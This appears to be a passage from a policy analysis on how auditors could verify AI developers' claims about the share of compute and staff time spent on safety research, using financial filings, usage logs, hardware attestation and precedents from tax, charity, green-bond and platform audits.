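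Dean and Larsen don't consider this baseline method robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. A slowdown would put developers under strong pressure to get around the limits, because every GPU-hour kept for capabilities research could help them stay ahead of competitors. Besides misclassified capabilities work, they worry most about compute missing from the company's records, which can also go uncounted without anyone intending to deceive. They also mention dishonest executives and staff who hide things from the company's leaders.

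They recommend that companies state explicitly in each disclosure that they are not using outside compute or misclassifying capabilities work. An auditor could then test those statements along with the percentage. They would also like legal penalties for misreporting, which they think would prompt chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. The estimate depends on developers accepting those measures, and on the measures working against a company with a strong incentive to defeat them. It comes from an argument about a proposed system, so it is much weaker evidence than a trial in which one team tried to hide compute and another tried to find it.

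How much an error of 6% matters depends on what it is a percentage of. In the paper's example, the slowdown cuts capabilities work from 66% of all compute to 20%. Even if the error were six percentage points of total compute, an auditor could easily tell whether the company had made that cut. But non-capabilities research is only 4% of the company's compute before the slowdown, so an error of six points would be larger than the whole amount. If the 6% is instead relative to the reported figure, a reported safety share of 6% could be anywhere from about 5.6% to 6.4%. That range is much narrower, though still slightly outside the tolerance in the earlier example. A method could therefore be precise enough to enforce a slowdown but too imprecise to confirm a small safety share.

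Anthropic probably faced less pressure than this over its published 6%, because it had not promised to reach any particular share. The baseline method might be adequate for a voluntary figure like that, but would be less adequate if a law or agreement later set a minimum.

### What Anthropic's prospectus can anchor

An auditor testing a company's claim about compute can use its accounts, one of the few sources the auditor doesn't have to build from scratch. Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026)). The first version listed compute and infrastructure costs of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026)).

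That half-year figure was probably not audited. A prospectus must normally contain audited annual accounts, but US rules generally allow unaudited accounts for part of a year. The September figures that Anthropic added in the amendment were probably unaudited too. CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on November 18. Anthropic needed the September figures because the June accounts would generally have become out of date on November 13.

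The accounts for 2025 should be a more reliable reference point. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Epoch AI's estimates for research and serving customers add up to $6.8 billion, so an outsider using press reports came within about 7% of the total.

An auditor could use the total cost to check whether the usage logs are complete. If Anthropic paid for far more capacity than its logs and idle time can explain, the logs are missing something. But the auditor would have to convert dollars to GPU-hours, and the sample week in July fell in a quarter when prices varied widely. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure costs of $18.808 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $9.86 billion for the third quarter after subtracting the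 first half. About $5 billion of Anthropic's compute that quarter came from short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multiyear ones (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026)).

If short-term capacity cost twice as much per GPU-hour, that $5 billion would have bought as many GPU-hours as $2.5 billion at long-term prices. An auditor who applied the long-term price to the whole $9.86 billion would overestimate the quarter's GPU-hours by about a third, and might wrongly conclude that a cluster was missing.

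Costs also reflect the capacity available to Anthropic rather than the capacity it used. The company recognizes these expenses "as compute becomes available to us", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments regardless of use, while Nscale, a smaller cloud provider, bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. An Nscale invoice is therefore better evidence that chips were available in a given week, but none of these providers' invoices show what Anthropic did with the chips.

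An auditor could also use the contracts to identify suppliers to contact. Tom's Hardware names eight and notes that the prospectus mentions other deals without describing them. The auditor could ask Anthropic for the full list, then write to each supplier to ask how much capacity it made available from July 13 to July 20. Some of the large contracts wouldn't matter for that week because, as with AMD, the first capacity isn't due until later (2027 in AMD's case).

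The prospectus is much less helpful on how Anthropic divided its compute. Of the $8.95 billion, $2.38 billion went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or between 66% and 73% of the total, for training, research and internal use. Some of that may not be research, since "internal use" could include Anthropic's lawyers or salespeople using Claude.

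Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic treats all its compute as one shared pool and that its prospectus doesn't explain how it allocates the cost among different kinds of work. Its financial auditors would have had reason to examine part of that method for the 2025 accounts, because the cost of serving customers affects reported gross profit. They would have had much less reason to break down research costs. An alignment experiment and a run to improve Claude's coding are both research expenses, so Anthropic could have moved all its safety chips to capabilities research on July 13 without changing any figure in its accounts.

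Even if the accounts had a line for safety work, an audit might not test it closely. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic's operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026 came to $34.5 billion. If its auditors set the materiality threshold at 1% of that, they would tolerate an error of up to $345 million. Safety compute might have cost about $750 million over the same period, assuming that research took two-thirds of compute and safety took 6% of research compute throughout. An error that the auditors considered immaterial could therefore equal nearly half of the spending on safety compute.

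### Can the chips prove what they were doing?

Logs and invoices are useful only if the people who keep them are honest and careful. Technical verification would reduce the need to trust them by getting evidence from the hardware or the computation.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is broadly right about quantities, since an outsider can count chips and measure electricity, but much less true of what the chips were working on. The paper also proposed workload monitoring that protects companies' secrets as one of its policy ideas, and noted that some of these ideas were already in pilots while others needed fundamental research.

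Some of the technology for checking claims about compute is already on sale. Since the H100, Nvidia has offered data-center GPUs that can produce a signed statement about their firmware and security settings, a feature called remote attestation. Cloud customers can use it to check that they are sending sensitive data to a genuine chip in a secure state. An auditor could use it to confirm that certain chips exist and are configured as the company claims. This would not show whether the chips were used for safety research, because a chip that passes the check can run any kind of research.

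Proposals for AI agreements go further. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending a proposed US-Chinese deal known as Plan A, describes a rule requiring data centers that train AI to be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up development of verification technology for agreements between parties that don't trust each other. Both treat such verification as something still to be built, so a practitioner testing a compute claim today should not plan on having it.

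An auditor could check that a computation took place by repeating part of it. Before a training run, the company would give the auditor a digital fingerprint of its code and data, which would reveal any later change. During the run, the company would save the state of the model at regular intervals. The auditor would then pick a few intervals at random, rerun each from its saved state, and compare the results with the company's. For a run of 1 million GPU-hours divided into 1,000 intervals, repeating 10 of them would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 1% of the total.

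This would be good evidence that the company ran that code on that data. The auditor would have to allow for small rounding differences between chips, and would need either access to some of the company's most valuable secrets or a secure way to run the code without seeing it. The method also suits a few large training runs better than thousands of small experiments, which make up a lot of safety research.

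Even a perfect proof of what computation a developer ran wouldn't show its purpose. Two teams might train the same model to refuse requests for malware, using identical code and data. One wants to study whether the refusals survive clever attacks, and the other wants a product that business customers will buy. The chips would perform the same operations, so the proofs would be identical, but a company might reasonably label only the first team's work as safety work.

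Some policies avoid this problem by requiring a simpler distinction. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one option in which a government would temporarily stop developers from improving their leading models, for example by requiring them to spend all their compute on inference. An auditor would then mainly have to distinguish inference from training. These are different computations, since training repeatedly updates the model and inference leaves it unchanged. The same test can't verify the share of compute spent on safety, because safety research uses both.

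Tracing how a job's results are used can help an auditor check how the job was labelled. The logs proposed by Dean and Larsen would show whether a model's output is used to train another model, and an auditor could look for similar links from research jobs. If a project labelled as safety work produced a dataset that the company used a week later to train its next commercial model, the auditor should question the label. The later use wouldn't prove the label wrong, since researchers often find unplanned uses for their work.

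The best evidence of the company's intent is usually what people wrote before the job ran, such as the project proposal and the request for chips. A researcher who needed 50,000 GPU-hours probably had to explain why, and that explanation may be more candid than one written later for an auditor. The auditor could compare it with the code, the label and the researcher's account of the project. If nobody had to justify a small experiment in writing, the researcher's account may be the only evidence of its purpose.

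## How could an auditor test a claim about staff time?

A scheduler logs the GPU-hours a research job uses, but few developers keep comparable records of how their researchers spend their time. Staff time still matters, because some safety research depends far more on people than on chips. An auditor testing a claim about staff time first has to find out what the company counted, and then usually has to rely on records the company keeps for other reasons.

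### Four ways to count the same people

Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees. Forty belong to its safety team and work only on safety. Another 200 engineers build products and infrastructure but spend a tenth of their time on safety. The company could truthfully report any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the safety team | 40 | 40 people | 4% |
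| People with safety in their duties | 40 + 200 | 240 people | 24% |
| Full-time equivalents | 40 + (200 × 0.1) | 60 | 6% |
| Hours worked, at 40 hours a week | 60 × 40 | 2,400 hours a week | 6% |

Each figure can change while the others stay the same. If everyone works 50 hours a week before a product launch, weekly safety work rises to 3,000 hours, but the company still has 60 full-time equivalents. If 100 engineers start reporting to the head of safety but keep their old tasks, the team grows from 40 to 140 and nobody does any more safety work. The company could also add a sentence about safety to every job description and then claim that all 1,000 employees have safety in their duties.

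A count of full-time equivalents is probably closest to what most readers want to know, but here it depends on the estimate that 200 engineers spend a tenth of their time on safety. If the auditor allows an error of 5%, as in the earlier examples, the true figure could be between 57 and 63. That error of three full-time equivalents, spread across 200 engineers, is 36 minutes each in a 40-hour week, and few people could describe their last week that precisely. The team's headcount is much easier to verify, but it leaves out a third of the company's safety work.

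### What the records show

Payroll is the best evidence that the claimed staff exist. It shows who worked for the company on a given date and on what contract, and an auditor can compare it with bank payments and tax filings. It may also show which team's budget paid for someone, but it is weak evidence of what they did. Contractors paid through an agency may be missing from it.

An organisation chart is usually enough to test a claim such as "40 people were on the safety team on June 30". Chan and colleagues rate counting AI researchers by team as moderately to highly feasible, because personnel departments already keep the data. They would leave out lawyers, marketers and people who build products on top of existing models, so the safety team's share would be higher by their count than as a share of all staff. The auditor should compare charts from before and after the date, since a company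 can redraw one quickly. After a transfer like Anthropic's, the auditor should also check that the engineers' tasks changed.

Job descriptions show what the company hired someone to do, but that person may have since moved on to other work. Project trackers, the software in which teams assign and close tasks, give more direct evidence of what people worked on. An auditor might find that an engineer closed 30 tasks in March, three of them on safety. The engineer may have spent much more or less than a tenth of the month on safety, because one task can take an hour and another two weeks. Code records don't reliably measure time either. The code often reveals a lot about a project's purpose, but a one-line correction can take days to find, and someone who writes safety policy may write no code at all.

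Interviews are better evidence of why work was done than of how much time it took. An engineer can often explain why a project existed and whether it would have gone ahead without a safety reason, though this is harder for dual-purpose work. But people remember unusual weeks better than ordinary ones, and they may know which answer their employer would like. The auditor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present.

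Time records measure staff time directly, but many salaried researchers don't keep them, and a timesheet filled in at the end of the month relies mostly on memory. Chan and colleagues propose software that would track researchers' time, perhaps by using AI to classify what is on their screens. They acknowledge that it would miss thinking done away from a computer and would raise privacy concerns. Their suggested categories, such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI-generated work, also don't show what the work is for. An engineer who spent a morning fixing a training script would get the same entry whether the script trained a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better advertisements.

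An auditor could combine these sources by picking engineers at random and reconstructing a recent week with each of them from their calendar, tasks and code. The sample would have to be large. If the 200 engineers spent an average of 10% of their time on safety, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points because many do no safety work and a few do a lot, a sample of 50 would give their total safety time to within about seven full-time equivalents, with 95% confidence. Getting within three would take a sample of about 130. A practitioner giving limited assurance would be unlikely to do that much work, so the company would do better to report the 40 and the estimated 20 separately.

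### Effort reports on federal grants

American universities have estimated staff time for the government for decades. A university can charge part of a professor's salary to a federal grant, so it needs evidence of how much the professor worked on that grant. Until 2014, the rules were in Circular A-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, and universities commonly met them with effort reports. After the work was done, the professor, or someone else with a suitable way to verify the work, certified how it had been divided, for example 40% on one grant, 20% on another and 40% on teaching. These were percentages of all the person's work for the university, not of a standard week, so 40% of a 60-hour week meant 24 hours.

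The circular acknowledged that teaching, research and administration are hard to separate, and accepted reasonable estimates. Even so, audits by the National Science Foundation's inspector general in the 2000s found that some effort reports were signed late, and others were signed by people who couldn't have known how the researcher spent the time. In 2008 Yale University paid $7.6 million to settle federal claims about its grant accounting, including a claim that researchers had charged all their summer effort to grants while spending part of the summer on other work.

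Many effort reports also came with the percentages already filled in from payroll, where they often reflected the grant's budget. A professor who signed without checking them was confirming the university's plan rather than the time actually worked.

New federal rules, the Uniform Guidance, replaced the circular in December 2014 and dropped its detailed requirements for certifying effort. Universities must now base salary charges on records that accurately reflect the work and are supported by internal controls. They can use budget estimates for interim charges but must correct them if the work turns out differently. Some universities have kept their effort reports, which the new rules still allow.

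If an AI developer's head of safety certified in January that 200 engineers on other teams had spent a tenth of the previous year on safety, the certification would give an auditor almost no additional evidence. Monthly statements from the engineers' own managers, checked against the project tracker, would be considerably better.

### Estimates of employee time in tax cases

Courts have examined similar estimates from companies claiming the US research tax credit, which covers some of the wages they pay for qualifying research. The claimant in *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Buch, 2019) was an Illinois company that mills and sells wheat flour. Its accounting firm had based the claim on employee interviews and company documents (EY, *Wheat milling company failed to show activities qualified for research credit*, 2019). The claim covered seven projects and included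 the work of millers and maintenance staff (RSM, *Tax Court disallows R&D credit for insufficient evidence*, 2019). The court disallowed $122,424 for one year and $116,246 for the next.

Siemer lost because it couldn't prove that any of the projects met the legal definition of research, so the accuracy of its hours hardly mattered. A developer could have the same problem if it kept accurate timesheets for work that didn't meet its own definition of safety.

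Employee time was central to the case of Little Sandy Coal, a shipbuilder's parent company that claimed the research tax credit for 11 new vessels. The company had to show that at least 80% of its research activities for a vessel were part of a process of experimentation (Justia, *Little Sandy Coal Co., Inc v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, 2023). A federal appeals court ruled against it in March 2023. In an opinion published by Tax Notes, the court faulted the company for relying on "arbitrary estimates" and the newness of the vessels instead of a principled way to divide its employees' activities. The court accepted that the company had done some qualifying research, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Life After Little Sandy*, but held that "something more, such as documentation of time spent on such activities, is necessary".

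According to BDO's *R&D Tax Credit Denied Where Taxpayer Failed to Demonstrate and Document*, the lower court recognized that the shipbuilder had no reason apart from tax to track some employees' work by project, but still held the company to its choice not to keep detailed records. AI developers are in much the same position, since they can run a research programme without knowing how many hours went to safety. They should start keeping records before they make a claim, because nobody can reliably recover those hours a year later.

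Companies still rely on estimates. In a case before the U.S. Tax Court (2023), a designer of air pollution control systems had claimed the research credit for 19 projects without any time-tracking system. The Tax Adviser's *The research credit* describes another case, in which the Internal Revenue Service challenged the evidence for how much qualifying work a company's president had done. Senior people's time is especially hard to document because they move between subjects all day. A developer that counted its chief scientist as half a safety researcher would probably have the same difficulty.

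The tax rules let a company count all of an employee's time if the employee spends at least 80% of it on qualifying work. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule so that its safety team wouldn't have to record every meeting about something else. But if all 40 members spent exactly 80% of their time on safety, the developer would report 40 full-time equivalents instead of 32, so it would have to disclose the rule.

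A practitioner can be more lenient than a tax court. Criteria for a staff figure may allow estimates, as long as the company uses a consistent method and readers know that the figure is an estimate. A guess by managers that the share was about a tenth would still be weak evidence for a number that the company published as fact.

### Content moderators under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act provides a closer comparison. It requires very large online platforms to publish information about the people who moderate their content, including their qualifications, their language skills and how accurate their decisions are in each official EU language. The platforms must also hire independent auditors every year to test whether they comply. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) is structured as an assurance engagement, with management's report on its compliance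 followed by the accountants' assurance report.

In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the first round of audits. Her table lists nine of the 17 platforms subject to the staffing rule as compliant, five as partly compliant and two as not compliant. The auditor of the remaining platform, LinkedIn, couldn't reach a conclusion.

Both non-compliant platforms had omitted or withheld information. X, formerly Twitter, "declined to engage in a live discussion on qualifications and linguistic expertise" with its auditor. Booking.com did not disclose its moderators' qualifications and omitted accuracy rates for five languages. Its auditor considered the omissions material and stopped testing.

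Some of the partly compliant platforms had collected the wrong data or made mistakes in their calculations. Amazon organised its staff and accuracy figures by national store instead of by language. Meta admitted that it had miscalculated moderator figures for Facebook and Instagram in two successive reports. Snapchat and YouTube didn't provide accuracy rates for each language.

LinkedIn's result is probably the most relevant to AI developers. The company had no documented list of the steps it took to turn raw data into published figures, so the auditor could not work out how to test them. An auditor would have the same problem with a developer that calculated its 60 full-time equivalents in a spreadsheet without recording where the inputs came from, even if the number were right.

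A verdict of compliance may also mean less than it appears to. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that the platforms supplied some of the benchmarks, and Zornetta objects that this let them choose the standard for their own assessment. She also found a discrepancy that one auditor seems to have missed. That auditor found that X had complied with a separate duty to send its moderation decisions to a public database. X's own report listed 19,828 automated actions, but the database had no entries in which X said that it had used automation. An auditor testing a developer's safety headcount should similarly compare it with anything else the company has published, such as job advertisements and the author lists of its papers.

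The second round did not resolve these problems. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, reports that transparency reporting, including under the article on moderators, remained a common difficulty. Only AliExpress and X changed auditors, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), and X's first auditor had been relatively critical.

The auditors generally worked to reasonable assurance, a higher level than a developer would probably choose for its first staff figure. They also had a law that specified what platforms must disclose, which an auditor of a voluntary claim about safety staff would not have. Content moderation is also easier to recognise than safety work.

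### Microsoft's 34,000 engineers

Microsoft has made one of the largest claims about staff time. It began its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. In September 2024, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) said the company had since dedicated "the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers" to the programme. The April edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) changed this to 34,000 engineers "working full-time for 11 months", and the November edition changed it to "the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time on security".

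The April wording is the most useful because it gives a time period. Thirty-four thousand engineers working for 11 months amount to 374,000 engineer-months, or about 31,000 engineer-years. But Microsoft gave this as the total since the initiative began, about 17 months earlier. The same work spread over 17 months would average 22,000 engineers.

A simpler explanation is that Microsoft may have repeated its September 2024 figure in April and added the period it covered, since the initiative was almost 11 months old at the time of the September report. In that case, the April total leaves out the most recent months of work. The November 2025 claim gives no period, and it refers to "security" rather than to the initiative, so it could include routine security work that Microsoft would have done anyway.

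An auditor could start by checking whether the figure is plausible. Microsoft reported about 228,000 employees in mid-2024, of whom about 81,000 worked in product research and development. The claimed time would equal 42% of that group's time for most of a year. This is possible, especially if Microsoft also counted contractors and engineers in other departments, but it is high enough that the auditor should ask how the company calculated it.

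Before an auditor could test the claim, Microsoft would have to define an engineer and a full-time week, and say whether contractors count. It would need a rule for counting security work within a larger task, such as two days spent on password checks during two weeks of work on a new feature. It would also have to say whether it measured the time or estimated it. A suitable assertion might read: "From November 2, 2023 to September 23, 2024, the time the company's engineers spent on tasks they had tagged as part of the initiative under the attached criteria averaged an estimated 34,000 full-time equivalents." The auditor could then sample the tagged tasks, check whether they belonged to the initiative, and test the method for converting them into time.

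Even then, the figure would not show how much Microsoft had increased its security work. If 20,000 full-time equivalents had already been doing similar work before November 2023, the initiative would have added only 14,000. Microsoft would need to count staff time in an earlier period by the same criteria to support a claim about the increase.

### When AI agents do the work

AI agents complicate all four measures because they do work that doesn't appear in a company's headcount or its employees' hours. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. If that number held around the clock, they would have worked about 5 million hours a week. Nobody knows how many of those hours equal one hour of a researcher's time, and the ratio would vary greatly between tasks.

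Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month under human supervision, and that AI did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90% of the total. A researcher who supervised five safety projects in a day might record eight hours, the same as a colleague who spent the day on one experiment without agents. Both records would be accurate, but an auditor could learn little from them about how much safety research either person produced.

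Agents can also distort a company's safety share. Suppose agents make the hypothetical company's safety staff 1.5 times as productive and everyone else three times as productive. The 60 full-time equivalents in safety would do the work of 90 people without agents, and the other 940 would do the work of 2,820. Safety would still account for 6% of staff time but only about 3% of the work. Chan and colleagues suggest asking employees how much AI speeds up their work and comparing the answers from safety teams with those from other teams. They warn, however, that people judge their own productivity poorly.

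*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the independent group Redwood Research, doubts Anthropic's claims about the size of these productivity effects and describes better measurement as "hard but doable". Until someone has measured the effects better, a developer shouldn't convert its agents into full-time equivalents.

Staff counts may also become harder to interpret over time. Anthropic has described a future in which 100-person companies could do the work of 100,000-person organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A safety team that shrank from 40 people to 10 might then be doing more than before. But fewer people would be available to notice AI agents' mistakes, so headcount would still matter to a reader worried about human oversight. Chan and colleagues add that headcount could stay high or even rise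 while some research tasks still need people.

Oversight may take little staff time. Anthropic's review system sends about 50 cases to people each week. If each took an hour, 1.25 full-time employees could handle them all. A figure for staff time would leave out nearly all of the automated monitoring.

Agents also weaken some of the auditor's evidence. When Claude writes most of a company's code, a change under an engineer's name may represent an hour of instructions and review rather than a week of programming. But agents are easier to audit than people in other ways. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems produce extensive logs of their work, which can include the instructions that started a task. An auditor could read what a researcher asked an agent to do and when, which is often better evidence of purpose than any notes the researcher would have made before doing the same work alone.

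## What happened when similar claims were assured in other fields?

Companies and charities often claim that a certain amount of their money went to a good purpose, and accountants have tested some of these claims. Such claims should be easier to check than an AI developer's, because money usually leaves better records than staff time does. Yet several received a clean opinion, and readers learned much less from them than they probably thought.

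### Apple's green bonds

A green bond is a loan to a company that promises to spend the money on environmental projects. Apple raised about $2.2 billion this way in November 2019. Apple's *Green Bond Impact Report Fiscal Year 2025 Update* (2026) includes a signed assertion that the company allocated $1.6 billion of the money between September 29, 2019 and September 27, 2025 to projects that met at least one of five eligibility criteria. The criteria, which Apple published in the bond's prospectus supplement before it had spent any of the money, cover renewable energy, energy efficiency, low-carbon design, carbon mitigation and carbon sequestration.

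The accounting firm EY examined the assertion under AICPA's standards, which means it gave reasonable assurance. In April 2026 it concluded that the assertion was fairly stated in all material respects. EY's report doesn't describe individual tests, but it lists what EY did not evaluate, including the projects' environmental benefits and the amount that went to each category. A reader can therefore rely on EY for the $1.6 billion, but not for Apple's statement that about $1.265 billion of it went to renewable energy.

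Some of the figures outside EY's opinion had problems. Apple estimates that the projects will prevent or offset 39 million tonnes of emissions over their lifetimes. It says in a footnote that this includes 7.3 million tonnes, almost a fifth of the total, that it had inadvertently left out before. Apple also says that it and its partners have financed over 2,200 megawatts of renewable capacity since fiscal year 2020, but the ratings firm Sustainable Fitch, in a review printed in the same document, gives the figure as over 3,400. Sustainable Fitch judged Apple's reporting to be "aligned" with the bond's framework, but stated that it had not verified Apple's information and was not giving limited or reasonable assurance. A hurried reader could easily miss the difference between its review and EY's.

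The $1.6 billion was easier to assure than a safety share because EY didn't have to establish how much Apple spent in total. If Apple had forgotten to list a solar farm, the assertion would still have been true, since the company would have allocated at least the amount it claimed. An AI developer could make a similar claim, such as "at least 50 million GPU-hours went to projects that meet the attached criteria." Readers would learn less from it than from a percentage, but the practitioner wouldn't need to search for clusters the developer had left out.

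Even this claim involves estimates. When a renewable power project that Apple has a long-term contract to buy from starts operating, Apple counts the present value of all the payments it expects to make. Suppose Apple expects to pay a wind farm $10 million a year for 15 years. At a discount rate of 5%, it would count about $104 million on the first day. If the farm produced a tenth less power than expected, Apple would have counted about $10 million too much. Apple warns that such differences may be material. A developer that counted compute it had reserved for safety but not yet used would have the same problem.

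Apple also doesn't have to keep the bond's proceeds in a separate account. According to the *Apple Green Bond Second Party Opinion*, Apple's finance department tracks them through an internal system and can use them to repay debt until it allocates them. Apple allocates the money by matching eligible spending to the amount it raised. EY's opinion therefore doesn't establish that the bond caused any project, because Apple might have paid for the same solar farms anyway. Similarly, a developer could reserve 6% of its chips for safety and fill the reservation with experiments it was going to run anyway.

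### JPMorgan Chase's $30 billion commitment

In October 2020 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, promised an additional $30 billion over five years to expand economic opportunity, especially in Black and Latino communities. By the end of 2021 it had reported $18.2 billion of progress. After SOC Investment Group and other shareholders pressed for an independent check, the bank hired PwC, another large accounting firm, to examine the figure.

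JPMorgan Chase's *2022 Racial Equity Commitment Audit Report* (2022) contains management's assertion and 13 pages of figures and criteria. The bank counted new programmes in full, but for existing kinds of lending it counted only the increase over 2019 levels. PwC gave reasonable assurance and a clean opinion. Under these criteria, the bank subtracted $687 million from its progress because its lending to small businesses in mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods had fallen from $1.35 billion in 2019 to $663 million in 2021.

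The larger items are more doubtful. The bank refinanced $9.7 billion of home loans for Black and Latino borrowers in 2021, against $4.7 billion in 2019, and counted the $5 billion increase toward its commitment. Interest rates were low in 2021, as the bank acknowledged, so many of those borrowers would probably have refinanced without it. Loans for buying homes, which do more to increase homeownership, grew by only $383 million, and their number fell by 1,293.

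The bank also counted $9.9 billion of loans to landlords who agreed to keep rents affordable. The programme was new, so there was no 2019 level to subtract. But about $7.5 billion of this, or 76%, refinanced loans that the bank already held. In return for the new condition on rents, the landlords got an interest discount of between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. The bank counted the full $7.5 billion, though the discount on those loans would cost it between $7.5 million and $22.5 million a year.

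Together, the two kinds of refinancing made up more than two-thirds of the $18.2 billion. PwC's opinion could still be correct, because the criteria allowed both kinds. According to SOC Investment Group's *Analysis of JPMorgan Chase Racial Equity Audit Report*, PwC stated that its opinion didn't cover whether the bank was achieving its commitment to advance economic growth and opportunity. The examination also left out the bank's promise to build a more diverse workforce.

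SOC complained that the bank and PwC had taken "the narrow perspective of a financial audit" (BNN Bloomberg's *JPMorgan investor lambasts deficiencies in racial equity audit*) and that the bank had written the report itself. Banking Dive cited a New York Times finding that $28 billion of the $30 billion consisted of activities the bank was already engaged in. The complaint about perspective is a little unfair to PwC, because SOC wanted an evaluation of the effect on communities, while the bank had hired PwC to provide assurance on a dollar figure.

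The bank says that preparing for the examination led to clearer reporting, including the 2019 baselines and the split between refinancing and new purchases. Without those details, readers couldn't have worked out how much of the progress was refinancing. The criteria and tables were probably more useful to readers than PwC's opinion.

AI developers could run into both of the bank's problems. If a developer moved its existing security testing into a new "safe deployment programme" and counted the programme in full, it would report a large increase without doing any more work. Subtracting a baseline would fix that, but the increase can still look generous if total computing use has grown faster. If safety work rose from 6 million of 100 million GPU-hours to 12 million of 300 million, the developer could truthfully report that safety work had doubled, even though its share of the total had fallen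 from 6% to 4%.

### Charities that reported no fundraising costs

American charities divide their spending between programmes, management and fundraising. Donors prefer charities that spend most of their money on programmes, so a charity has a reason to count ambiguous costs as programme spending. This is the closest precedent here to a developer's safety share, because both split one pool of costs between a purpose that readers admire and others that they don't.

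Charities also do dual-purpose work, such as mailing a leaflet that explains the symptoms of a stroke and asks for a donation. Since the late 1990s, American accounting rules have let a charity count part of the cost as programme spending only if the mailing meets tests of purpose, audience and content. Otherwise the charity generally has to treat the whole cost as fundraising. This resembles Anthropic's rule of counting ties as capability work, though the charity rules are much more detailed and apply to charities generally.

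A charity reports the split to the tax authorities on Form 990, which auditors don't normally examine. Larger charities often also have their accounts audited, and the auditor gives reasonable assurance on those accounts as a whole. In 2000, 37% of nonprofits that received at least $50,000 in private contributions reported no fundraising costs, as did more than 18% of those that raised $5 million or more (The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*). The study's researchers thought it implausible that so many charities had spent nothing on fundraising.

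*Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) found that inappropriate reporting at least partly explained why some charities reported zero fundraising costs. Some of these charities were visibly raising money on the internet. Zeros were also more common where donations or managers' pay depended on the reported share of spending that went to programmes. A developer that ties executives' bonuses to the share of resources it reports spending on safety may create a similar incentive to misreport.

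*Misreporting Fundraising* used a more direct test, comparing the telemarketing campaign reports that some states require with the same charities' Form 990 filings. It found that 74% of the filings failed to report the telemarketing expenses properly, and that smaller and less closely monitored charities were more likely to get them wrong. Some of the errors probably came from weak bookkeeping rather than dishonesty. An auditor uses the same method when comparing an AI developer's logs with its cloud provider's usage statements.

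There is some good evidence that the audited figures were better. More than a quarter of 4,889 nonprofits with at least $500,000 in private gifts claimed on their 1996 returns to have spent nothing on fundraising. Many had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and had reported this correctly in their audited accounts. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* describes one organization whose audited accounts showed more than $500,000 in fundraising expenses. Almost a year later, nobody there had noticed the error in its return. These comparisons are between two documents from the same charity, so better-run charities choosing to have audits can't explain the differences. But different people may have prepared the accounts and the return, so the comparisons don't completely isolate the auditor's contribution.

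Audits didn't remove the problem, though. CFO (2007) described an organization whose audited statements also showed no fundraising costs. Nonprofit Accounting Basics gives the example of a charity that reported no such costs even though it sent direct mail and had a part-time employee who did nothing but fundraising.

Part of the explanation may be that moving a cost from one category to another leaves total spending unchanged. Suppose a charity spends $20 million, including $300,000 on fundraising that it records as programme work. If the auditor sets materiality at 2% of total spending, or $400,000, the auditor can leave the error uncorrected, and donors will see accounts with no fundraising costs. An auditor engaged to check the fundraising figure itself would tolerate only a much smaller error. A developer that wants assurance on its safety share should therefore commission it separately,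 even if the share also appears in its audited accounts.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

At Facebook, independent assurance covered a process instead of an amount. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged the company with misleading users about their privacy. To settle the charges, Facebook agreed to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years for 20 years. An AI developer might similarly ask for assurance that it has a fair process for giving compute to its safety researchers.

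In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls, such as training for new employees and privacy reviews of new products. Facebook's management wrote the assertions, which also served as the criteria. PwC, which Facebook had hired, tested the controls and gave a positive opinion, the form used for reasonable assurance. It concluded that, for the two years to February 11, 2017, the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' information (Associated Press' *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018)).

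During that period, in 2015, Facebook discovered that the developer of a personality-quiz app had sold information on millions of users to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica (Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018)). The public learned the scale of the leak from the press in 2018.

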